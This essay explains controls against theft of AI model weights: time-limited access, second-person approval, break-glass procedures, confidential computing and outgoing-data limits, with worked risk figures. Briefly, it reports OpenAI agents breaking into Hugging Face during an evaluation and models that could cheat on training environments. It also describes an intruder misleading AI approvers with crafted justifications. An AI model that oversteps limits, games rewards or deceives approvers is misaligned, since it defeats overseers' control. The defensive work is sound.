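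Suppose Ana, one of the eight, wants to compare two checkpoints. She is no longer a permanent member of the role that can read them, only eligible for it, which means she has none of its permissions but may request them. Google uses this arrangement for the systems behind its products, as *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) explains.

Ana requests read access to the two checkpoints and states how many hours she needs and why. The reason is most useful if a program can check it. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend citing a ticket or case rather than writing free text in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the Google engineers' book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. For instance, when a support worker views a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Ana could cite a registered experiment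 that lists both checkpoints.

The access service then applies the company's policy by checking that Ana is eligible, that her laptop is company-managed, that the experiment is current and that she hasn't asked for more hours than the policy allows. Only requests that pass every check go to a human approver.

If the approver agrees, the service issues a short-lived credential, a small piece of data that the storage system accepts as proof of permission until it expires. The service signs the credential cryptographically so that Ana can't change the expiry time. It also logs who asked for access, to what, why, who approved it and when it began. An investigator can later look up who could have read the file at a given time, at least for access granted through the service.

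The credential stops working after four hours, so the researcher's access ends even if no one remembers to revoke it. Under the role-based arrangement, the researcher kept the old access when no one did.

Ending a grant early is harder. If the security team suspects malware on Ana's laptop after one hour, a storage system that checks only the signature and the time will keep accepting her credential for another three hours. The storage system also needs to check a list of cancelled credentials. Even that may not stop a copy already under way. Unix, for example, checks permission when a program opens a file, not each time the program reads from it. To cut Ana off, the company also has to close her sessions and stop the programs she started, and it should do the same when a grant expires normally.

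### Temporary membership, short-lived credentials and zero standing privilege

People often treat these terms as interchangeable, but a company can have one without the others.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Many systems issue them for an hour and renew them automatically for as long as the person stays in the role. A credential that somebody finds in an old log file will have expired, but Ana's account can still get a new one at any time, so she has standing access.

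Temporary membership limits how long a person has a role, but it does little good if they can use the role to create a key that still works after the membership ends.

Zero standing privilege means that nobody has always-on permission to the protected resource. Microsoft calls its version Zero Standing Access. Its engineers have no standing privileged access to the live Microsoft 365 service or to customers' data, and request access through a system called Lockbox. Making each person's access temporary doesn't achieve this on its own. Barrett and colleagues mention access that follows the on-call rota, so that each engineer has it only during her shift. Somebody still has access at all times, and an attacker who learns the rota knows whose account to target.

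As with permanent roles, the claim has to cover administrators who could give themselves access, in this case by making themselves eligible and approving their own requests.

Customers of Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business software, can require Microsoft engineers to get their approval before accessing their data. Microsoft drops the request if the customer doesn't approve it within four days, and revokes approved access after eight hours. It offers similar customer approval on Azure, the cloud on which OpenAI built its research environment. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, notes that Microsoft acknowledges a handful of emergency or legal situations in which this approval could be bypassed. A developer that rents its machines may therefore have zero standing privilege among its own staff and still be unable to block its cloud company's access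 in those situations.

### What the hours measure

Standing access is open for all 8,760 hours of a year. If Ana instead takes thirty grants of four hours each, her access is open for 120 hours:

(30 × 4) / 8,760 ≈ 1.4%.

If the other seven researchers follow the same pattern and no two grants overlap, one of the eight accounts can access the weights for 960 hours a year, or 11% of the time.

The 1.4% is the chance that an intruder who controls Ana's account for a single moment, picked at random, finds the weights open. Intruders usually stay longer than that. If her grants are evenly spaced, one begins every 292 hours, and an intruder who holds the account for w hours overlaps with at least part of a grant with probability

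(w + 4) / 292,

until that reaches certainty.

| Time the intruder controls the account | Chance of overlapping with a grant |
|---|---|
| A moment | 1.4% |
| One day | 10% |
| One week | 59% |
| Twelve days or more | 100% |

In practice, grants cluster in time. If Ana read the weights only on thirty consecutive working days, a week-long intrusion at a random time of year would overlap with a grant about 13% of the time. But an intruder who can read her calendar would pick a week when she has access. Time limits protect well against brief intrusions and against credentials that someone steals now and tries later, but much less against an intruder who is prepared to wait.

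An intruder who waits for a grant may need only one. Malware on Ana's laptop can act through her session while she works, and its requests will carry the right credential and come from the right device during approved hours. A one-gigabit connection is fast enough to copy Kimi K3's files within a four-hour grant, and a ten-gigabit connection would take only 21 minutes. Cutting the grant to one hour would reduce the exposure figure by three quarters but would not prevent the theft over the faster connection.

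A limit on outgoing data addresses this. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it combines the two measures. Permission to use model weights expires automatically, and separate controls restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold them. To keep an intruder from copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes within one four-hour grant, the limit would have to be below about 0.87 gigabits per second. An intruder who took a piece during each of Ana's thirty grants would have 120 hours, so the limit would have to be below about 29 megabits per second, which is slow even for a home connection. Anthropic called its controls preliminary and said it expected to reach limits low enough that stealing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

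The exposure sum also counts only the hours Ana used, not the hours she could have had. If approvers grant all her requests, she can get access whenever she wants, and so can anyone who controls her account. Anthropic's classification of insiders by risk reflects this. It groups people who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights with people who have persistent access.

Requiring members to request access still makes some difference when an intruder takes over an account. An intruder whose account has standing access can read the files without alerting anyone, and the activity looks like ordinary work. If the account is only eligible for access, the intruder has to wait for a grant or make a request, which another person sees and the service records. This may be the better argument for just-in-time access, and the 1.4% figure doesn't measure it.

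### OpenAI's AccessManager

In June 2024, OpenAI described AccessManager, the service through which its staff request permissions. It sends each request to the approvers specified in the policy for that resource. Policies can be strict or loose, and access to the research storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one person. Grants to sensitive resources expire after a set period unless the holder renews them.

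OpenAI didn't publish the length of that period, the number of approvers or the rules for renewal. The renewal rules matter a good deal. If renewing takes a fresh review by several people, the grant really is temporary. If it takes a click, a researcher can keep her access for as long as she remembers to click, and the main thing the system removes is access that people have forgotten about. (Removing that is still worthwhile.)

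AccessManager also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to suggest narrower roles. People who need a resource often don't know which role covers it, so they request a broad one that is sure to work. With AccessManager, they could search for the resource and see more specific roles that grant access to it. OpenAI relied on requesters to catch bad suggestions, along with several approvers for roles whose policy required them. Requesters are a weak check on breadth, since an overly broad role works for them as well as the right one. For roles without multi-party approval, much would depend on whoever wrote the role.

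OpenAI combined the approvals with network limits. Its research environment blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, which makes it harder for someone with approved access to copy weights out. OpenAI also said that research sometimes requires exceptions to its controls, with other safeguards to compensate, but gave no examples.

That was the position in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI was recruiting a manager to develop the system further. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, the recruitment notice, lists the work:

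- making routine access automatic, and sensitive access time-bound and dependent on context
- building a catalogue of resources and a map of who can reach them, so that the company can explain access decisions
- replacing "broad standing privilege" with access tiered by risk
- giving AI agents their own narrow, temporary permissions, with no shared credentials
- making emergency access exceptional

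A job advertisement describes what a company wants and may overstate it. This one does suggest that, two years after the AccessManager post, some OpenAI staff or programs still had broad standing privileges on some systems. It doesn't name those systems, so it isn't evidence that anyone had standing access to model weights.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists the changes the company made to its research environment afterwards, including fewer standing privileges and stronger isolation for programs that run untrusted code. It gives no figures for how many privileges OpenAI removed. Software that misbehaves on a company's own machines can also use standing access.

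### Google's Zero Touch Production

Google has tried to remove the need for people to have access to the live systems behind its services. Under its Zero Touch Production project, every change to these systems must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency route that Google audits.

Google's Zero Touch Prod project began largely as a defence against mistakes. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) describe someone who means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the cluster's name and takes down a busy one. They also estimate that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one is 1.4% for a team of 14 and 75% for 1,400 engineers.

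Google's main tool is the safe proxy, a program that sits between engineers and the machines they manage. Google describes one, the Tool Proxy, in another chapter of the book. To stop a job, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy then waits for someone from a group of senior administrators to approve it before running it and returning the result. Engineers can't bypass the proxy except in emergencies, because the target machines otherwise refuse direct connections.

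The approver in this arrangement agrees to one command, whereas an ordinary grant allows anything the role permits for several hours. If Ana asked to run a particular comparison on two checkpoints, an intruder in her session could do very little with the approval.

Where no such tool exists, engineers can request temporary membership of a role, typically for less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, they must cite an ongoing emergency. Google says these grants are extremely rare for its most sensitive roles and that staff review every one afterwards, partly to find out which missing tool made it necessary.

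In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their team of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running, changes live systems. The team runs security services. Its members must use automation if they can, then a tool that guides them through a fixed procedure, then a single command that a colleague has approved for one use, and emergency access only as a last resort. In the year the team started to enforce this order, the number of approved manual commands fell by half from the previous year. Nobody on the team could change the live systems alone through standing access.

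The Google security team doesn't automate everything. A person occasionally replaces one set of credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year. An AI developer will have many such jobs, because research changes faster than anyone can write tools for it. Google's results come from that one team's mature services, and a training cluster would probably need more approved one-off commands.

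#### The 13% estimate

The book estimates that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of "all Google-evaluated outages". Czapiński and Wolafka's slides, from the year before the book came out, describe how Google's engineers arrived at a figure of that size. The engineers set criteria for which outages the project covered, reviewed a sample of post-mortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest.

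The slides give the result as 13% of all outages "in scope", which might mean the same as the book's wording or might mean 13% of a smaller group. If only half of Google's outages were in scope, for example, the share of all outages would be 6.5%. Neither source gives the sample size or the criteria. The estimate also depends on engineers judging afterward what a system they were promoting would have prevented, and it counts outages that the system would only have made less severe.

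The 13% is a rough internal estimate about reliability, and it doesn't measure how many thefts such controls would prevent. It does help with the business case, because a company that restricts access for security reasons may recover some of the cost by having fewer accidents. Czapiński and Wolafka say Google saved significantly more from avoided outages than it invested, but they don't publish the figures.

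### Break-glass access

Strict controls can lock out the people who need to repair them. If a faulty update makes the access service refuse everyone, engineers may need that service's permission to log in and fix it. Break-glass access lets them in. Barrett and colleagues define it as a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely in an emergency, and trace the name to fire alarms behind glass.

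They advise companies to restrict emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service up, monitor every use closely, and test it regularly. For networks that normally don't trust users just for being in the office, they recommend that emergency access work only from particular rooms with extra physical security, called panic rooms. They note the irony that this fallback relies on location, which these networks are designed to distrust.

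Google requires another person's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services. The exception is a lockout, when nobody can get in by normal means. For lockouts, Google has login keys that one person can use alone. It keeps these keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the full session whenever someone uses them.

Different failures also need different emergency routes, as Czapiński and Wolafka set out. A company with only one route will open access to everything even when a small part breaks. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, and the request should probably alert the security team. If something the proxy depends on is down, such as the central log, the proxy can store its logs locally and keep running. The engineer needs direct membership of the powerful groups only if the proxy itself is down.

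The alarm should go to people who cannot use the emergency route themselves, and nobody who uses it should be able to silence the alarm. Recording what the user does next is harder. Barrett and colleagues note that a log of someone opening an interactive session reveals little about what they did, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many command-recording tools. An emergency route that opens a general-purpose login on a machine with weights therefore gives its user the most freedom and makes their actions the hardest to reconstruct.

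Beekley and Bird's team allows emergency access only if an incident needs an immediate change, the tools can't make that change, the approval process is unavailable, and the engineer is someone who should have access to the system. The team practises regularly so that people remember how it works. After each use, someone from another team asks whether there was a good reason.

#### How it becomes routine

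Emergency ("break-glass") access is usually quicker than the normal route, so an engineer with a deadline may use it just because the approval system is slow. The colleague who reviews and approves that use may have done the same last week. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, reviews can become rubber stamps and break-glass use "an everyday occurrence". A security team that gets two break-glass alarms a year can phone the engineer each time, but one that gets twenty a day will start to ignore them, including any set off by an intruder.

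Google's engineers suggest several ways to resist this. A team can review the previous week's uses of emergency access at its regular meeting, where colleagues are well placed to notice someone repeatedly opening a resource she doesn't need. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. The most effective remedy is probably to treat each use as a sign that a tool is missing and build it, since people stop bypassing a control once it no longer blocks their work.

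Making emergency access as unpleasant as possible would be a mistake, though. In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, also part of the Google book, Adkins, Valchev and colleagues argue that a dependable way to bypass strict controls persuades nervous teams to accept them, so long as the teams see it as a last resort. They also suggest keeping a small group on standby to grant exceptions quickly, and recording each exception so that somebody deals with it later. Researchers who fear being locked out before a deadline are likely to make unofficial copies of checkpoints, which is worse than an occasional alarm.

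AI developers have this problem too. In May 2025, Anthropic listed resolving and reducing exceptions to, and bypasses of, its security controls among its next steps. No AI developer appears to have published how often its staff use emergency access to weights.

### A serving outage at night

Suppose the servers running a company's AI model start to fail at three in the morning, and customers around the world get error messages. Ben, the on-call serving engineer, needs approval to log in, but neither of the two approvers is answering the phone.

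Ben, the on-call engineer, may not need to log in to the servers. He has to restore the previous version if a software update caused the fault, restart the machines if they have frozen, or send the traffic to another data centre if one has failed. None of this involves reading weights. The company can set up these actions in a safe proxy and let him run them alone, with a limit on how many servers he can restart at once. Even if the weight files are damaged, he can tell the deployment program to copy them again without opening them himself.

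The remaining cases are unforeseen faults that can be resolved only by accessing a machine that has the weights in memory. The company has to decide in advance how to handle them.

An organization could give the on-call engineer standing access to the weights. This allows a quick response, but someone's account then has access all year to cover a few emergencies.

It could approve requests automatically if nobody answers within, say, fifteen minutes. This is worse, because an intruder with Ben's account would only have to ask while the approvers are asleep. On Power Platform, by contrast, Microsoft gets no access if a customer doesn't answer its request.

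One option is to let Ben use emergency access on his own. This restores the service sooner, but Ben already has access when the alarm wakes the security team. If the weights can be copied out over a ten-gigabit connection in 21 minutes, someone has to wake up, understand the alarm and cut him off within that time. An intruder could even cause an outage to justify using emergency access.

Or it could pay for a second person to be on call at the same time, preferably in a time zone where it is daytime. Google's talk assumes two people on call at once and teams split between two sites, and its rule for critical services assumes that an approver can always be found. For a large AI developer, another on-call rota costs little compared with a frontier model. A start-up with ten engineers would find it much harder to afford, and may have to accept that some outages will last until a second person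 is awake.

Accepting a longer outage is usually better than letting one person access a released model's weights unsupervised. The company can refund customers for an outage, but it can't get back copied weights. The decision is easier for an unreleased model, because no customers depend on it and the request can almost always wait until morning.

The company still needs a plan for when the approval service is down and can't process a second engineer's approval. It could keep the emergency keys in a safe that takes two people to open, and keep limits on outgoing data in force while the keys are in use. Two engineers could then repair the servers, but neither could easily copy the weights off the company's systems.

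## Approval by a second person

Second-person approval makes the access service wait until another authorised person agrees to a request. Without it, an intruder who controls Ana's account and laptop could cite one of her experiments on a Saturday night, pass the automatic checks, and get four hours with the weights. A time limit does not stop such a request. If Carla has to approve it, the intruder must also take over her account or fool her. Carla can ask Ana whether the request is hers, preferably by phone or in person, because the intruder may be answering messages sent to Ana.

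Requiring two people for sensitive access is much older than AI. Banks split a vault's keys or combination between two employees. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. Even a conscientious approver can't recognise an improper request without understanding it.

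Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) appears to be the first public proposal by an AI developer to adopt the rule across the industry. It recommends "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to the critical systems. Staff would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic was still putting this into practice at the time.

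### Anthropic's system

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system for controlling access to model weights that the company had working by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

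The security key is a small device that proves the employee's identity only to the genuine login site, so a fake login page like the one that fooled Twitter's employees would collect nothing the attackers could use. The justification gives the approver something to check. Asking for authorisation at the time of the request rules out a blanket approval given weeks earlier, which an intruder could use without anyone noticing.

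Anthropic says the system makes it less likely that any one compromised account will expose the weights, and leaves less activity to monitor for attacks. It describes the control as established practice at other security-conscious companies. It hasn't said who may approve requests, how long approved access lasts or how often approvers refuse. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the rule covers weights and "other sensitive resources", and withheld part of the description for public safety reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rule now covers everything in the 2023 proposal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the controls on unreleased weights, but doesn't explain how it works.

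### Access, commands and code changes

Carla might approve Ana's request to read two checkpoints for four hours, Ana's request to run one particular command, or a change to a program that handles weights. These approvals protect against different threats.

| Threat | Approval of access | Approval of a command | Approval of a code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder requests the weights from Ana's account | Can stop it | Can stop it | No effect |
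| Malware acts during a session that Carla approved | No effect | Limits it to the approved command | No effect |
| Ana copies more than her experiment needs | No effect | Can stop it | No effect |
| An engineer makes the deployment program send the weights elsewhere as well | No effect | No effect | Can stop it |
| An administrator gives herself permission to read weights | No effect | Can stop it, if she has to use a command | Can stop it, if the company keeps its access rules in code |

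Approving a command gives the approver the most control, but only if she can tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The approval should cover the script's contents as well as its name, and should lapse if anyone edits the script afterwards.

A harmless-looking command can also finish a theft that began earlier. Suppose an intruder in Ana's session gets approval to convert a checkpoint to a more compact format and save it in a folder of evaluation results. Two days later the intruder asks to send that folder to an outside testing firm that the company often uses. An approver who sees only the second request would take it for a routine transfer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026)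 calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. In the paper's example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it has built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the request does not show what the file contains.

Code review matters because an engineer who can change the deployment program doesn't need to request access. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a designated team to own the critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

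### How much a second person helps

Let p be the probability that an intruder controls Ana's account and uses it to request the weights. The request succeeds if the intruder also controls Carla's account, which again has probability p. It also succeeds if Carla controls her own account but waves the request through, which has probability r. The chance of a wrongful grant is

p(p + (1 − p)r).

If p is 2%, an invented figure, and Carla approves half of all bad requests, the risk is about 1%, half the 2% risk without an approver. If she never approves a bad request, the risk falls to 0.04%, a fiftieth of the original. Nearly all of the 1% risk comes from Carla's mistakes. Her account becomes the more likely route only when r, the share of bad requests she approves, is below about 2%.

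Adding a careless approver helps less than making the existing one careful. If two people must both agree and each approves half of all bad requests, the chance is about 0.5%. With a single approver who approves a tenth of them, it is 0.24%. Two approvers may also do worse than the formula predicts, because each may assume the other has checked.

The formula also understates the risk by treating the two accounts as independent. In one attack, a single malicious library infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. If an attacker who took over Ana's account had a 30% chance of having Carla's too, then even with a perfectly careful Carla the risk would be 0.6%, fifteen times the earlier figure.

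It also assumes that the intruder must get past Carla in particular. If any of ten people may approve, the intruder needs only one of their accounts, and the chance of having at least one is 18%. The risk is then about 0.37% even if all ten are perfectly careful. The service, not the requester, should therefore choose the approver.

An intruder may also ask again after a refusal. If each approver accepts one bad request in ten, an intruder who asks five approvers has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. A service can lock an account after a refusal and allow only one open request at a time. These limits reduce the number of attempts, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) notes that each remaining attempt is still judged by a person who can make mistakes.

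Finally, the formula leaves out malware that acts during a session Carla was right to approve.

### Why approvers say yes

People can do worse than an r of 50%. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen and made twelve decisions, and half the proposals broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the volunteers' error rates, with p at 2%.

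| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Chance of a wrongful grant |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 1.1% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 0.5% |

More information reduced the errors, but the median decision took 39 seconds with the full log and 16 seconds with the short description. The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests with the last screen (14%) than with the first (8%). The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

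The volunteers were unpaid, recruited through social media, and judging AI agents rather than colleagues. A trained approver should do better. But half the requests in the study were bad, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Carla might approve hundreds of requests without seeing a bad one, which would make it harder for her to stay alert.

Vague reasons make Carla's job even harder. If Ana writes "debugging", Carla has nothing to check. Reviewers can insist on more specific reasons. *ReLEAF* (2026) describes a pilot of a data-sharing system that received 40 requests and rejected 11, either because they risked disclosing private information or because they lacked project details. Some of the rejected requests had only placeholder text for the project description.

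The number of requests also affects how carefully approvers check them. If eight researchers each make thirty requests a year, as in the last section's example, approvers handle about one per working day. With 200 researchers, they would handle 24 a day. If a proper check, including a phone call, takes five minutes, that is two hours of work every day, and approvers will be tempted to skip the call. A short list of eligible people therefore makes each approval more reliable and leaves fewer accounts to attack.

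Anthropic has had trouble with a similar task, reviewing the reinforcement learning environments it uses to train models. These are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and the company's software flags ones that a model could cheat on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. This workload seems a likely contributor to the mistaken dismissals, though Anthropic doesn't say it caused them. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

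Reviewers may also grow less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The code changes weren't getting smaller, and the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

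The AI agents may have written better code by the end, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so their study can't supply a value for r. They suggest remedies that would suit access requests, such as rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine long runs of approvals.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of the 290 reports it examined partly to users who let an AI agent act without asking them, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

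An approver from the requester's own team knows whether the experiment exists and whether the requester is on holiday. But the approver may share the requester's deadline and may soon need the requester's approval in return. A company could have a teammate confirm the purpose and someone outside the team check that the request covers no more files or hours than the purpose needs.

A company can measure r directly if its security team occasionally has staff submit bogus requests and counts how many are approved. These tests would also give approvers practice at refusing. No AI developer appears to have published a figure for r.

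### Collusion, small teams and delay

Two employees who agree to steal the weights can defeat a two-person rule. In February 2026, Anthropic's protection goals still did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights, so the company did not claim that approval stops them.

Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for a dishonest employee, who must recruit an accomplice and risk being reported. If the service picks one of eight approvers at random, a single accomplice will get the request only one time in eight. The employee could withdraw the request and try again, so the service should treat repeated withdrawals as a warning. A company can also look for suspicious patterns across its records. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour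 by insiders.

Small companies have fewer people who can approve requests. Anthropic claimed in 2023 that even emerging laboratories could adopt two-party control, but gave no example of one that had. In a ten-person start-up, the same two friends may approve each other's requests all year, which is weak protection if one of them is dishonest. Two-party control could protect against a stolen account better there than in a large company, because the approver may sit near the supposed requester and can ask whether they made the request.

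Approval also makes people wait. A developer can reduce the delay by requiring approval for fewer requests, but must choose carefully which to exempt. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested different policies in simulations that assumed each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and found that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software workers decide what permissions to give AI agents, suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. By that standard, a developer could let Ana rerun a registered evaluation without approval, but require it for any command that copies weights to a new place.

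### AI models as approvers

An AI model could answer requests in seconds at any hour and read the whole log each time. But it would make mistakes too. In the tests in *Approve What, Exactly?*, AI approvers refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, or about 2% after allowing for a flaw in the test material. An intruder could also write a justification designed to mislead the model, and test the wording beforehand on a similar model.

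*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A model trained on Carla's past approvals might therefore learn to approve the kinds of requests she approved only because she was tired.

It is safer to let the AI refuse a request or pass it to a person, but never grant one itself. Suppose it stops 80% of bad requests and Carla, as before, approves half of the bad ones she sees. If their mistakes are independent, the risk in the 2% example falls from about 1% to about 0.2%. It will fall by less if Carla checks less carefully because she thinks the AI has already checked.

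The company also has to decide what happens when the AI reviewer and the human approver disagree. In the *ReLEAF* pilot, an AI reviewer kept rejecting one participant's request, but the participant submitted it for human review anyway and the expert approved it. The expert may well have been right, but if researchers learn that a person will usually overrule the AI, its refusals will stop mattering. A human approver who overrules the AI should have to write down why, and somebody else should read the reasons.

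## Letting staff use weights without copying them

If Carla approves Ana's request, Ana's session can read the weight files, and so can any malware running in it. But Ana only needs to know how two checkpoints differ. The checkpoints take up terabytes, while the answer might be a chart and a page of numbers. If a program on a protected machine compares the checkpoints and returns only those results, Ana can do her work without her session being able to read the weights.

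Much research is like this. A program has to read the weights, but the person only needs what the program works out from them.

| Task | What the program does with the weights | What the person needs back |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Loads them and answers prompts | Text and scores |
| Fine-tuning | Reads a checkpoint, changes it and writes a new one | Error curves and sample answers |
| Converting formats | Rewrites the numbers in a smaller or faster form | Evidence that the new version gives the same answers |
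| Debugging numerical faults | Looks for values that have overflowed or become invalid | Usually a summary of each layer, occasionally some raw values |
| Reading activations (the model's intermediate results) | Runs the model and records them | Anything from one chart to terabytes of recordings |

An engineer who suspects that a faulty chip has corrupted a checkpoint may want to see individual weights, but a few thousand are normally enough. Activations are harder to handle, because interpretability researchers often ask questions that nobody has written a program for.

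### Central copies and storage rules

A company can't control how people use the weights if copies are scattered across its systems. A central registry holds the official copy of each model version, with a name and a fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents). A job requests a model by name, and the registry checks the job's identity and sends the files to the machine that will run the job. RAND suggests keeping weights in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, where researchers can't make their own copies.

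The company also has to stop the job from saving the files somewhere else. It can let any identity that reads weights write only to the registry, and add an overriding rule that denies writes everywhere else. A script that tries to save a converted checkpoint in a shared folder then gets an error. The rule also has to cover each machine's own disk, where the *FlashNext-RL* training run saved its 923 GB checkpoints. A team that needs the speed of a local disk could use an encrypted area that the system wipes when the job ends. Anthropic lists restricted storage locations among its security measures but doesn't explain how they work.

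For less demanding threats, RAND accepts regular searches for stray copies instead of a technical block. Searching by fingerprint is unreliable because changing one number in a file changes its fingerprint. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried hiding a label in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. They could still read the label after further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal. A label can't prevent theft, but investigators could use it to identify which copy leaked.

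The registry should also encrypt the files and keep the keys in a separate service that releases them only to approved machines. A stolen disk or backup is then useless. But an intruder who controls an approved machine can still read the decrypted weights from its memory.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while a machine is using them. It works in four steps:

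1. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This is called attestation.
3. The key service checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software, and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The weights reach the chip in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them in memory that the rest of the machine can't read.

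With confidential computing, an administrator who controls the server could still stop the job but couldn't read the weights. OpenAI proposed in 2024 to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, so that only authorised hardware could decrypt them. It cautioned that the technology was new on GPUs and that versions on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

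The chips have improved but still have security gaps, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an industry task force's draft on defending AI systems against the most capable states. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist. The draft mentions a research design, Ascend-CC, that doesn't rely on the main processor, but warns that new hardware security features take years to develop.

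Confidential computing also can't ensure that a company's approved software is safe. If that software returns the weights to anyone who sends a certain kind of request, even a chip with no flaws will run it as written.

### Interfaces that run approved operations

A company can limit what the software returns by giving staff a fixed set of functions instead of the weight files. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that applications reach a model through a narrow interface like this, and compares it to the safe proxies engineers use to access live systems.

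Suppose an evaluator wants to test a checkpoint. She names the checkpoint and the test, and the interface checks that she is allowed to use both. It then runs code that the security team has reviewed on a machine that holds the weights, and sends back the scores. She cannot run her own code on that machine.

RAND outlines two functions that would let trusted researchers, and no one else, fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. The first takes the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent words, runs the model on them and returns the final layer's output. The second takes an error signal for the final layer and returns the corresponding signal for the input. With both, a researcher could train a small add-on that adjusts the model's input. Changing the weights themselves would need a further function that makes the update behind the interface.

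Some functions that look harmless can reveal the weights. If a function returns one weight by its position, a script can call it repeatedly until it has them all. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply any loss function they like. A loss function normally measures the model's error as a single number, but a researcher could write one that ignores the model's answers and returns weight number 5,012, then change it to return number 5,013. A reviewer approving the interface therefore has to consider everything a function could return for any input, which is much harder than checking whether it copies a file.

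Even the interface that customers use can leak a small part of a model's weights. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and others that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface. This shows that a function can reveal some weights without returning them directly.

### Limits on outgoing data

Since reviewers will miss some leaks, a company can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A thief can disguise the data but can't send it faster than the connection allows. The table shows how long it would take to send out a two-terabyte model at different speeds, both at full size and compressed to a sixteenth of that size.

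| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | Sixteen times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 570 years | 36 years |

RAND gives the 400-kilobyte figure as an example for a server where authorised researchers may run any code. At that speed, the company has little need to worry about what the code does. At a megabyte a second, its security team has between a day and three weeks to notice the theft, and at a gigabyte a second it has almost no chance of noticing in time.

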